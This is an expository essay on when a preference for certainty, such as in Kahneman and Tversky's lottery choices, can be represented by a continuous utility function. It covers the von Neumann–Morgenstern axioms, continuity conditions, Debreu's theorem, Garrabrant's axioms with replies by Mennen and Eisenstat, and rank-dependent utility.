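# When a preference for certainty can be represented by a continuous utility function, and what fails when it cannot

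## Lotteries, certainty and what a utility function is asked to do

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when the results of its options are uncertain. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. People depart from this rule in a fairly regular way. For many, an option loses more appeal when it stops being certain than any such average can explain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the certainty effect in 1979. An agent with this preference may still rank all its options consistently. We can then ask whether a function more flexible than a weighted average can reproduce the ranking by giving each option a number, and whether that function is continuous, meaning that a slight change in an option changes its number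 only slightly. The answer depends on exactly how the agent favours certainty.

### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Outcomes can be anything the agent cares about, but sums of money make the simplest examples. A sure outcome is also a lottery, called a degenerate lottery, which gives that outcome probability 1. Given two lotteries p and q and a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q is the lottery that yields p with probability λ and q otherwise, so each outcome x has probability λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

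The running example uses four lotteries from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. B, C and D pay 0 with the remaining probability.

| Lottery | Payoff | Probability | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.25 | 750 |
| D | 4,000 | 0.2 | 800 |

If Z is a payoff of 0 for sure, then C = 0.25A + 0.75Z and D = 0.25B + 0.75Z. C and D are therefore A and B, each mixed with Z in the same proportion.

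Treating a mixture as a lottery like any other assumes that only the final probabilities matter to the agent, however many draws produce them. People do not always satisfy this assumption. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes an experiment in which most subjects preferred a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The experimenters then split the same odds into two stages. Subjects had a 75 percent chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage, and those who remained got either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. Most subjects chose the $30, although they had to choose before the first draw. Someone who gives both answers has no single ranking of lotteries in the sense used here, and no function on lotteries can describe both answers.

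An agent weakly prefers p to q, written p ≽ q, when it finds p at least as good as q. The preference is strict if q ≽ p does not also hold, and the agent is indifferent if both hold. A function V that assigns a number to every lottery represents these preferences if, for all lotteries p and q, p ≽ q exactly when V(p) ≥ V(q). Only the order of the numbers matters, so V cubed represents the same preferences as V.

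The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount of money that the agent finds just as good as the lottery. If an agent has transitive preferences, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery, then the certainty equivalents form a utility function that represents the agent's preferences in units of money.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which V can take the form of an average. They published the theory in 1944 and a proof in their second edition of 1947. Later writers tidied the axioms, and the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has four, for all lotteries p, q and r:

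- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Solvability: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: for every λ above 0 and no greater than 1, p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r.

The theorem, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is an outcome utility u, a function from outcomes to numbers, such that

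p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The function u is also unique up to a positive affine transformation. This means that one may only multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The restriction to finitely many outcomes is common (the Cambridge monograph *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts it too), and Fishburn shows that extending the result to infinitely many outcomes takes further axioms. The mathematics is beyond dispute, and disagreement is about the axioms. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof of both existence and uniqueness that a computer has checked line by line, using the proof assistant Lean 4.

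The encyclopedia and many textbooks call solvability "continuity", but that name better fits a stronger condition used in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015). This condition requires that, for every lottery q, the set of lotteries at least as good as q and the set of those at most as good as q are both closed. If every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as q, the sequence therefore cannot converge to a lottery worse than q. Fishburn uses a third, weaker condition, often called Archimedean. It requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse than q. He describes it as "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than a piece of intuitive rationality. Given completeness, transitivity and independence, solvability and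 the Archimedean condition are equivalent. Without independence they are not, so it is useful to keep the names separate.

People reject independence more often than any other axiom. Its defenders usually appeal to a two-stage lottery. Suppose a first draw leaves the agent with nothing three times out of four, and otherwise gives the agent A or B, whichever the agent chose in advance. The choice makes no difference in the three bad cases, so they argue that the agent should choose between C and D just as it would between A and B. Fishburn accepts this argument when a single draw governs both lotteries. When separate, causally unrelated events determine the outcomes, he thinks the two-stage picture creates an illusion, because the agent is comparing two whole distributions with no shared bad case to cancel.

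### Two meanings of risk aversion

An agent that obeys all four axioms can still be cautious with money. Let u(x) = √x, which is concave, meaning that each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The utility of A is √3,000, about 54.8, and the expected utility of B is 0.8 × √4,000, about 50.6, so the agent takes A, giving up 200 in expected money for certainty. It would accept any sure amount above 2,560 in place of B, since 2,560 has the same utility as B's expected utility and is therefore B's certainty equivalent. Daniel Bernoulli used this reasoning in 1738 to explain why people buy insurance, and economists ordinarily call this kind of caution risk aversion. It is consistent with expected utility, so a preference for A over B is not by itself evidence of a certainty effect.

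People also use "risk aversion" for a willingness to give up expected utility itself. This usage makes sense only if something other than the theorem fixes u. The theorem derives a u from an agent's choices only if those choices maximise the expectation of u, so an agent with such a u never gives up any expected u, and an agent that breaks one of the axioms has no such u to give up.

Bernoulli's utility, which Fishburn writes v to distinguish it from u, measures how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another. In Fishburn's illustration, someone who prefers $100 to $40 as strongly as $40 to $0 puts $40 midway between $0 and $100 in v. The midpoint in u is the sure amount the person would swap for a coin flip between $0 and $100. If that amount is $30, the person who takes it instead of the coin flip gives up expected v, because $30 is below the midpoint in v, but still maximises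 expected u. Some writers Fishburn mentions would reserve the term "risk aversion" for this case, where u is a concave function of v.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys a second cup as much as the first but dislikes putting a guaranteed cup at risk. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so the theorem, if it applies to them, gives both a concave u over that range. The claim that only the second drinker gives up expected utility assumes that there is a fact about how much each drinker values a cup, beyond what the drinker would choose.

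Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a fact. Constructivists hold that preferences define utility, so there can be no further evidence about it. Some realists think that utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, which introspection might also reveal. Wedgwood, who himself uses "utility" for a measure of preferences, cites Lara Buchak's suggestion that it may correspond to a "real mental state" which preferences merely help one to discover. Buchak's own theory takes an intermediate position. It derives u from choices, but through a theorem with weaker axioms that also derives a separate attitude to risk. An agent can fail to maximize the expectation of this u.

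A ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to determine v, as the forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* correctly argues. The functions x and √x rank all sure amounts the same way, but lottery B has the higher average under x and lottery A has the higher average under √x. Which lottery has the higher expectation therefore depends on the spacing of the numbers as well as their order.

### What the four lotteries rule out

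For the question of representation one can leave the nature of u open, because the choices that Kahneman and Tversky observed defeat every u at once. Of 95 subjects, as Fishburn reports, 80 percent preferred A to B and 65 percent preferred D to C, and more than half had both preferences. (A footnote in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues has 65 percent choosing C over D, which looks like a swap of letters. The same footnote has more than half choosing A and D together, and that could not happen if only 35 percent chose D.)

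Set u(0) = 0, as the freedom to add a constant allows. If an expected-utility maximiser had both preferences, then

A over B: u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000);

D over C: 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and, multiplying by 4, 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two lines contradict each other whether u is concave, convex or discontinuous. An expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent must choose either A and C or B and D. With u(x) = x^α, the agent takes A and C if α is below about 0.78, and B and D if it is above. The agent with the square-root utility therefore takes C in the second choice, unlike most of the subjects who also choose A. Since C and D mix A and B with Z in the same proportions, choosing A and D also violates independence directly.

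The algebra assumes that a payoff of 0 is the same outcome in B as in D. Some defenders of expected utility deny this. They argue that ending up with nothing brings regret after turning down a sure 3,000 but hardly any in D, so the two zeros deserve different utilities. The contradiction then disappears. The encyclopedia notes two worries about this reply. If we can always redescribe outcomes, the axioms may rule nothing out. The agent must also rank some very odd lotteries, because the theorem covers every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "nothing, and regret at having refused a certain 3,000" for sure, even though there was never anything to refuse. The first worry seems more serious here, since a theory that can fit any choice by relabelling outcomes does not explain a preference for certainty in particular. In what follows, outcomes are sums of money, and a payoff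 of 0 is the same outcome in every lottery.

### Three senses of "continuous utility function"

"Continuous utility function" has at least three meanings, and the contradiction concerns only one of them. It therefore does not show that people who choose A and D have no continuous utility function in the other senses.

In the first sense the function is u, and continuity means that a small change in a payoff makes a small change in utility. The square root is continuous in this sense. In the second sense the function is V, on whole lotteries, and continuity means that a small change in the payoffs or the probabilities makes a small change in V. The third sense demands of V that it also be linear in probabilities:

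V(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).

Expected utility has this last property, and independence is what forces it.

When payoffs can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone does not guarantee that u is continuous or that V is continuous in payoffs. For example, suppose an agent needs 1,000 to pay a debt and cares about nothing else, so u is 1 for payoffs of 1,000 or more and 0 below. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms and its V is linear in probabilities, but the value of a sure payoff jumps at 1,000.

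Continuity does not imply linearity either. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an explicit V, continuous on lotteries over a bounded range of money, that puts A at 3,000 and B at about 2,904, but D at about 535 and C at about 530. This V is the smaller of two certainty equivalents, each from a different continuous u. Choosing A and D is therefore compatible with a continuous u and a continuous V, but not with a V that is linear in probabilities. *On The Independence Axiom* cites a theorem of Gérard Debreu's to point out that an agent can drop independence and still have a well-defined function on lotteries.

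### Three cases

However, some preferences for certainty cannot be represented by a continuous V, and some cannot be represented by any V. Three agents that all choose A over B and D over C illustrate the possibilities.

The preferences of the first agent, just described, can be represented by a continuous V. This agent still prefers a slightly less certain version of A to B. If A is replaced by a 0.99 probability of 3,000, V is about 2,959, which is still above the 2,904 for B.

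The second agent values a lottery at its expected money and adds a bonus of 300 if the outcome is sure. A is then worth 3,300 against 3,200 for B, and D is worth 800 against 750 for C. This agent's preferences can be represented by a function V, but not by a continuous one. If the agent is offered 3,000 with probability 1 − ε and nothing otherwise, it prefers B however small ε is, because the offer is worth less than 3,000. At ε = 0 the offer becomes A, which the agent prefers to B. Any function that represents these preferences must therefore put A above B and all the nearby offers below B, so it must jump at A. Solvability fails as well, since no mixture of A and Z is as good as B without being better.

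For the third agent no real-valued V exists. It ranks lotteries by their guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff that has any chance of occurring, and uses expected money only to break exact ties. A guarantees 3,000 and B guarantees nothing, so it takes A. C and D both guarantee nothing, so it takes D, which has more expected money. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because a dictionary likewise orders words by their first letter and uses the second only for words that share the first. Lotteries with the same guaranteed minimum can still differ in expected money, so V would have to give each possible minimum its own interval of the number line, and a continuum of minimums would need more separate intervals than the line can hold. The third agent would take even a sure payoff of 1 over B, whereas the second, with its bonus of 300, would take B over a sure 100.

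## From a ranking of lotteries to a continuous function

When only finitely many outcomes are possible, every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries has a continuous V. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a more general theorem in 1954. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, trace its core to a 1941 paper by the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg on rankings without ties. The converse is easier to prove. If V is continuous, the lotteries worth at least V(q) form a closed set, and so do the lotteries worth at most V(q). So an agent with complete and transitive preferences has a continuous V exactly when those preferences are continuous, whether or not they satisfy independence. The agent that adds a bonus of 300 to sure outcomes fails the continuity condition, because the set of lotteries no better than B contains lotteries arbitrarily close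 to A but not A itself.

### How the proof works

With n possible outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three outcomes. If the outcomes are 0, 3,000 and 4,000, the corners are the three sure payoffs. A is a corner, B and D lie on the edge between 4,000 and 0, and C lies on the edge between 3,000 and 0. Two lotteries are close when every outcome has nearly the same probability in both.

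The proof uses a countable dense set of lotteries, which is a set that can be listed as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and that contains lotteries arbitrarily close to any given lottery. The lotteries whose probabilities are all rational form such a set.

The first step is to show that whenever p ≻ q (p is strictly better than q), some lottery on the list ranks strictly between them. Let U be the set of lotteries better than q and L the set of lotteries worse than p. Continuity makes both sets open, because each is the complement of a closed set. Every lottery belongs to U or L, because a lottery that is no better than q must be worse than p. Neither set is empty, because U contains p and L contains q. A simplex is connected, so two non-empty open sets can cover it only if they overlap. The overlap is open, so it contains a lottery from the list.

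One can now build a V by giving d₁ a weight of 1/2, d₂ a weight of 1/4, and so on, and letting V(p) be the total weight of the listed lotteries that are worse than p. If p is better than q, every listed lottery worse than q is also worse than p, and by the first step at least one more listed lottery is worse than p, so this V represents the preferences. However, V is not continuous, because it includes the weight of d₁ only for lotteries better than d₁, and so jumps by at least 1/2 between those and the lotteries that tie with d₁.

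Debreu removed such jumps with a lemma about closing gaps in a set of numbers, but it is shorter to choose numbers without such gaps from the start. We leave out the listed lotteries that tie with the best or the worst lottery. The remaining lotteries have no highest or lowest, and between any two that do not tie there is a third. Georg Cantor proved that one can pair any countable ordering of this kind, in order, with the rational numbers strictly between 0 and 1. We give each remaining lottery d its number f(d), with ties sharing a number, and let V(p) be the least upper bound of f(d) over all remaining lotteries d that are no better than p (or 0 if there are none). Then V(p) is above f(d) exactly when p is better than d, and below f(d) exactly when p is worse than d. For each d, the set of lotteries better than d and the set of lotteries worse than d are both open. Because the numbers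 f(d) are also dense in the interval, V is continuous.

The proof never mixes two lotteries, so it does not need the independence axiom. V also carries much less information than an expected utility, because only the order of its values matters.

### Four conditions that share a name

Solvability and the Archimedean condition are both weaker than full continuity, and without independence they are no longer equivalent. When one lottery is ranked strictly between two others, solvability requires some mixture of those two to be indifferent to it. The Archimedean condition requires one mixture of the two to be better than the middle lottery and another to be worse. A fourth condition, mixture continuity, is stronger than these two but weaker than full continuity. It requires that, for any lotteries p, q and r, the set of λ for which λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ q and the set for which q ≽ λp + (1 − λ)r are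 both closed.

Mixture continuity is full continuity along straight lines. *Expected utility, independence, and continuity* (Ozbek 2023) shows that it implies both solvability and the Archimedean condition. To see why it implies solvability, suppose p ≽ q ≽ r and consider the mixtures λp + (1−λ)r for λ from 0 to 1. The values of λ that make the mixture at least as good as q form a closed, non-empty set, and so do the values that make it at most as good. Together these sets cover the whole interval, so they must share a value of λ, at which the mixture is exactly as good as q.

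Neither solvability nor the Archimedean condition implies the other. Suppose one sure outcome is best, another is worst, and all other lotteries tie in the middle. Solvability holds because any mixture of the best and the worst ties with everything in the middle. But no such mixture is better than a lottery in the middle, so the Archimedean condition fails. In *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022) construct a ranking of points in a plane that satisfies an even stronger Archimedean condition but not solvability. Along part of one edge, a point's value is its coordinate if that is rational and 0 otherwise. No mixture of the two ends of this stretch therefore has an irrational value between 0 and 1, although points elsewhere in the plane do.

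The gap between mixture continuity and full continuity is harder to picture. Uyanik and Khan illustrate it with a function that Angelo Genocchi and Giuseppe Peano published in 1884. Let x be the chance of 4,000 and y the chance of 3,000, with 0 as the only other outcome, and set

V = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴),

with V = 0 for a sure payoff of 0. Along any straight line this function is continuous. If an agent mixes a fixed lottery with more and more of the sure 0, for example, V falls smoothly to 0. But let the chance of 4,000 always equal the square of the chance of 3,000. A 10 percent chance of 3,000 with a 1 percent chance of 4,000 has V = 1, and so does a 1 percent chance of 3,000 with a 0.01 percent chance of 4,000. These lotteries approach a sure 0 along a curve, and their value stays at 1 until it drops to 0 at the end. The ranking satisfies mixture continuity and has a V, but no continuous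 one.

Nobody is likely to have those preferences, but the same gap arises for a more natural reason when payoffs can vary as well as probabilities. Suppose an agent dislikes having many possible results and values a lottery at its expected money minus 1,000 × (1 − Σp(x)²). The penalty is zero for a sure outcome and grows as the probability spreads over more payoffs. This agent chooses A (valued at 3,000) over B (2,880) and D (480) over C (375). Its V is continuous in probabilities. But an even chance of 3,000 or 3,001 is worth only 2,500.5, and as the second payoff falls towards 3,000, the value stays near 2,500 until the two payoffs merge into a sure 3,000. Mixture continuity allows this jump because it only covers changes in probabilities, and the jump comes from changing a payoff. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), a model of aversion to complicated lotteries, similarly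 assumes mixture continuity rather than full continuity, because full continuity would also apply where one branch of a lottery splits in two or two branches merge.

### Garrabrant's axioms

If an agent's preferences are not known to be fully continuous, it is natural to ask how much one can recover from solvability and some assumption about mixtures that is weaker than independence. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who had come to reject independence, put the question in a forum post, Garrabrant's *Concave Utility Question*, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. His axioms are as follows, where p ∼ q means that the agent is indifferent between p and q. (The labels A1 to C5 are his and have nothing to do with the lotteries A to D.)

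| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent can compare any two lotteries | p ≽ q or q ≽ p |
| A2 | Preferences are transitive | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r |
| A3 | Solvability | If p ≽ q ≽ r, then q ∼ λp + (1 − λ)r for some λ in [0, 1] |
| A4 | Mixing in something at least as good never makes a lottery worse | If p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)q ≽ q for every λ in [0, 1] |
| A5 | If mixing p into q does not improve q, then p is no better than q | If λ > 0 and q ≽ λp + (1 − λ)q, then q ≽ p |

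A5 is the strict version of A4 and is easier to read in reverse. If p is better than q, then a lottery that gives any chance of p, however small, and q otherwise must be strictly better than q.

He then lists five conclusions, each of which adds to the one before:

- C1: some function V represents the preferences.
- C2: V is also quasi-concave, so that V(λp + (1 − λ)q) is never below the smaller of V(p) and V(q).
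- C3: V is also continuous.
- C4: V is also concave, so that V(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).
- C5: V is also linear, which turns that inequality into an equation.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives C5 from A1, A2, A3 and independence. Garrabrant asked whether A1 to A5 imply C4. They do not, and the discussion of mixtures covers why V need not be concave. This section is about continuity, so it considers where the axioms fall short of C3.

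### A ranking with no function at all

A1 to A3 do not even guarantee C1. With two sure outcomes X and Y, a lottery is just a probability of X between 0 and 1. Two lotteries belong to the same group if their probabilities of X differ by a rational number. Each group is countable, so there are uncountably many groups, and each group has members in every interval, however short. The axiom of choice guarantees that the groups can be well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of groups has a first member. Suppose the agent is indifferent within each group and prefers later groups to earlier ones.

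This ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies solvability, since the line between any two distinct lotteries contains a member of every group. But no V can represent it. In a well-ordering, every group except a possible last one has an immediate successor, so V would have to leave an interval between the values it assigns to the group and its successor. These intervals would not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, so there would have to be uncountably many rational numbers, but the rational numbers are countable.

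Debreu's proof fails at its first step for this ranking. All the lotteries with a rational probability of X are in one group, so the lotteries in the countable dense set are all tied and don't separate any others. The ranking also violates A4, because a mixture of two good lotteries can be in the worst group.

### Mennen's example and its mirror image

Adding A4 and A5 rules out the well-ordering but does not guarantee continuity. In a reply to Garrabrant's post, Alex Mennen gave a simple example in which one sure outcome X is worse than every other lottery, and all the other lotteries tie. An agent would have these preferences if it dreaded certain ruin and saw every chance of avoiding it as equally good.

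The ranking satisfies all five axioms. A function that is 0 at X and 1 elsewhere represents it, so A1 and A2 hold. A3 holds because there are only two levels, so whenever p ≽ q ≽ r, q ties with p or with r. For A4, suppose p ≽ q. If q is X, no lottery is worse than q, including any mixture. If q is not X, then p is not X either, and mixing two lotteries other than a sure X never produces a sure X, so the mixture ties with both. For A5, if q is not X, then q is at least as good as every lottery. If q is X, a mixture of p and X is no better than X only if p is also X.

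Yet no continuous V exists. Every lottery other than X must have the same value v, and X must have a lower one. Lotteries that give X with probability 1 − ε have value v for every positive ε, but they converge to X, so V jumps there. Solvability does not rule out this jump because it compares a mixture with a third lottery ranked in between, and no lottery is ranked between X and the others. The Archimedean condition does not rule it out either, since it applies only when there are at least three levels of preference. Li says that condition requires preference to pass from the best lottery to the worst "without sudden jumps". That is a fair description when independence also holds, but Mennen's agent satisfies the condition and its preferences still jump. The stronger version that Ghosh and colleagues use rules this agent out because it applies even when there are only two levels.

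Mennen's agent dislikes certainty. An agent with the opposite preference ranks X for sure above every other lottery and is indifferent among the rest. If X is 3,000, this agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between C and D, which violates independence. A1, A2 and A3 hold as before. A4 also holds. Suppose p ≽ q. If q is X, then p must also be X, and so is any mixture of them. If q is any other lottery, it is at the bottom of the ranking, so no mixture is worse. A5 fails. If q is any lottery other than X, mixing some X into it gives a lottery that is still uncertain and so ties with q. A5 would then require q to be at least as good as X, which it is not.

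On lotteries over finitely many outcomes, A1 to A5 together exclude every upward jump, whether or not it occurs at a sure outcome. Suppose p is better than q, but p is the limit of lotteries that are no better than q. Every line from p to a corner of the simplex has a stretch, starting at p, where all points are better than q. If the corner is better than q, this stretch is the whole line, by A4. If it is not, some point s on the line ties with q by A3, and every point between s and p is better than q by A5. By A4, all mixtures of points on these stretches are also better than q, and together they fill a neighbourhood of p. The lotteries that approach p must eventually enter this neighbourhood, which contradicts the assumption that they are no better than q.

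An agent that satisfies A1 to A5 can penalise a sure outcome discontinuously but cannot reward one discontinuously. For a preference for certainty, this matters more than Mennen's own example.

### Eisenstat's theorem

Sam Eisenstat, also replying to Garrabrant, proved that A1 to A4 do give a quasi-concave V when there are finitely many outcomes. Both Mennen's agent and its mirror image therefore fall under C2. His proof relies heavily on mixtures, unlike Debreu's, and has four steps.

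First, there is a worst lottery. By A4, a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two, and by repetition the same holds for mixtures of any number of lotteries. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so no lottery is worse than the least preferred sure outcome.

Second, there is a best lottery. This is harder to prove because a mixture can be better than all the sure outcomes in it. Each lottery a has a set of lotteries at least as good as a, and given any two of these sets, one contains the other. Since the simplex is also closed and bounded, there is a point b that has members of every one of these sets arbitrarily close to it. We need to show that b is at least as good as any given a. If a is itself best, the proof is done. Otherwise, some lottery a′ is better than a, and there is a sequence of lotteries c₁, c₂, c₃, … that converges to b, all of them at least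 as good as a′.

Eisenstat now replaces this sequence with a straight line. He picks finitely many of the cₙ that span the same flat space as the whole sequence, and lets d be their average. Every lottery in some small ball around d, within that flat space, is a mixture of the chosen cₙ, so by A4 it is at least as good as a′. If some cₖ is very close to b, then the ball contains a lottery e such that a mixture of cₖ and e lies on the line between b and d, very close to b. By A4 that mixture is at least as good as a′, and so is everything between it and d. As cₖ gets closer to b, this covers the line from b to d, except perhaps b itself.

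Suppose b were worse than a. Then d ≽ a′ ≻ a ≻ b, so by solvability some point on the line from b to d is exactly as good as a. But b is worse than a, and every other point on the line is at least as good as a′ and therefore better than a. This is a contradiction, so b must be at least as good as a.

Third, lotteries never get worse along the line from the worst lottery w to the best lottery b. If s and t are two points on this line, with t nearer to b, then t is a mixture of s and b. Since b is at least as good as s, t ≽ s by A4.

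Fourth, we score each lottery p by its match on this line. Since b ≽ p ≽ w, solvability gives some μ for which μb + (1 − μ)w ∼ p. Several values of μ may satisfy this, but by the third step they form an interval, and V(p) is its midpoint. Lotteries that tie share an interval and so have the same score. If p is better than q, the interval for p lies entirely above the interval for q. So V represents the preferences, and A4 makes it quasi-concave.

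For the mirror-image agent, b is the sure X and w can be any other sure outcome. The agent ranks every lottery except X equal to all the points on the line with μ below 1, so V is 1/2 for those lotteries and 1 for X, and it still jumps at certainty.

This proof requires that there be finitely many outcomes. Eisenstat notes that in more general spaces, A1 to A3 and an additional continuity axiom give a function whose values lie on the "long line". The long line consists of uncountably many unit intervals laid end to end, so it does not fit inside the real line.

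### Closing the gap below C3

In Mennen's example and its mirror image, the jump crosses a gap where no lottery's value falls. Garrabrant therefore considered another axiom, B2: if p ≻ q, then some lottery is worse than p and better than q. At one point he thought he had a counterexample, an agent that assigns 1 to any lottery with some chance of z and otherwise assigns the probability of x. This agent satisfies B2 and has a jump, but it violates solvability. A mixture of z and another outcome y is worth 1 if it contains any z and 0 if it contains none, so it never ties with a 50/50 lottery between x and y. The discussion ended with "maybe it works".

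Uyanik and Khan proved that, for preferences on a simplex that satisfy A4, solvability and B2 are together equivalent to full continuity; Ghosh and colleagues restate the theorem. Debreu's theorem then gives a continuous V, and A4 makes it quasi-concave, so A1 to A4 with B2 imply C3. If A5 also holds, the proof is short. A5 already rules out upward jumps, so only downward jumps remain. Suppose lotteries at least as good as q converge to some p that is worse than q. B2 gives an r between p and q in preference. Eisenstat's argument from the second step gives a line that starts at p and on which every other point is at least as good as q. By solvability, some point on the line must be exactly as good as r. But p is worse than r and every other point is better, which is a contradiction.

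Garrabrant also showed that A5 and B2 make A4 redundant, given A1 to A3. Suppose p ≽ q but some mixture m of p and q is worse than q. By B2 and solvability, some mixture n of q and m ranks strictly between q and m. On the line from p to q, m lies between p and n, so m is n with some p mixed in. Since n is better than m, A5 gives n ≽ p. Then n ≽ p ≽ q, which contradicts n being worse than q. The result fails without B2, because an agent that ranks one particular coin flip below everything else, and is indifferent among all other lotteries, satisfies A1, A2, A3 and A5 but violates A4.

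B2 is a mild assumption about how finely the agent ranks lotteries, at least for anyone who cares about small changes in probability. But together with A4 and solvability, it rules out every jump at certainty, so an agent with a discontinuous bonus for sure outcomes must violate at least one of the three. The agent with the bonus of 300 violates solvability and A4. It values a sure 3,000 at 3,300, but it values a 90 percent chance of 3,000 and a 10 percent chance of 4,000 at only 3,100, even though it prefers a sure 4,000 to a sure 3,000.

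### How little continuity independence needs

Independence alone does not guarantee that V exists. Ozbek describes an agent that compares lotteries by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. The agent's preferences satisfy independence, but no real-valued function represents them, for the same reason as with other lexicographic preferences. Under independence, however, even limited continuity implies much broader continuity.

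*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2025) shows that, with three outcomes, an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence is an expected-utility maximiser with fully continuous preferences if it is indifferent between any two distinct lotteries. Suppose such an agent prefers 4,000 to 0 and finds a sure 3,000 exactly as good as a 75 percent chance of 4,000. By independence, it must be indifferent among all lotteries in the triangle that lie on the line through these two, and among all those on any one parallel line. For instance, mixing one part of each lottery with three parts of a sure 0 makes a 25 percent chance of 3,000 as good as an 18.75 percent chance of 4,000. The parallel lines fill the triangle, so the agent ranks every lottery by its chance of 4,000 plus 0.75 times its chance of 3,000. It therefore chooses B over A and D over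 C.

With four outcomes, the agent needs three tied lotteries that do not lie on one line, and each further outcome requires one more tie in a new direction. Without independence, these ties do not guarantee continuity. Bauch gives the example of an agent with lexicographic preferences that compares lotteries first by the chance of one particular outcome, except that it is indifferent among all lotteries that give this outcome a chance of exactly one half. The agent has all the ties that the theorem requires, but they do not imply ties between other lotteries, and its preferences satisfy none of the four continuity conditions above.

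Ozbek weakens both independence and continuity. He replaces independence with two of its consequences. The first, which he calls scale independence, is that mixing each of two lotteries with the worst outcome in the same proportion never changes their ranking. The second, betweenness, is that a mixture of two lotteries ranks strictly between them, or ties with both if they tie with each other. For any two outcomes other than the worst, his continuity axiom requires one tie between lotteries over those two and the worst, where one lottery gives a higher chance of the first outcome and the other gives a higher chance of the second. In the triangle of 0, 3,000 and 4,000, a single tie between a lottery with more chance of 3,000 and one with more chance of 4,000 is enough for expected utility.

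Some such tie is necessary, however. An agent could rank lotteries first by the share of the total chance of winning that falls on 4,000, and use the total chance only to break ties. These preferences satisfy scale independence and betweenness, but no V represents them.

A stronger continuity assumption also allows a weaker independence assumption. In a second theorem, Ozbek assumes a strong form of mixture continuity, which lets both lotteries in a comparison change as λ changes. The only independence he then needs is that when two fifty-fifty mixtures have one half in common, replacing that half with the same lottery in both never changes their ranking.

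None of these simplifications helps with an agent that chooses A over B and D over C, because those choices violate scale independence. For such an agent, continuity has to be assumed directly or come from conditions like A4 and B2 that allow the certainty effect.

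## Continuous functions that favour certainty

A continuous function V can represent a preference for certainty. Economists have constructed several that rank A above B and D above C, and the best known of these also respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its chance of exceeding each payoff level is at least as high, and is higher for some level. An agent that only wants more money has no obvious reason to choose a dominated lottery.

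### Rank-dependent utility

One way to favour certainty is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) = p/(2 − p) before averaging. An outcome then loses a third of its weight when its probability drops from 1 to 0.8. However, an agent that weights each outcome separately makes absurd choices. In a lottery with an even chance of 3,000 or 3,001, each outcome has a weight of 1/3, so the agent values the lottery at about 2,000. It would rather have 2,500 for sure, although the lottery cannot pay less than 3,000.

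The economist John Quiggin's theory of 1982 avoids this by weighting the chance of getting a given payoff or more. Let x₁ to xₙ be a lottery's payoffs from lowest to highest, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The rank-dependent utility of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here u and w are continuous and strictly increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The agent counts the lowest payoff in full, since it cannot get less, and adds each further increase at a reduced weight. An even chance of 3,000 or 3,001 is now worth 3,000 plus a third of 1. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

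With u(x) = x and w(p) = p/(2 − p), the four lotteries have these values:

| Lottery | Payoff | Chance of winning | Weight | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 2,667 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 429 |
| D | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 444 |

The agent chooses A and D, although u is linear in money. Going from B to A raises the chance of winning by 25 percent and its weight by 50 percent. Going from D to C also raises the chance by 25 percent, but raises its weight by only 29 percent.

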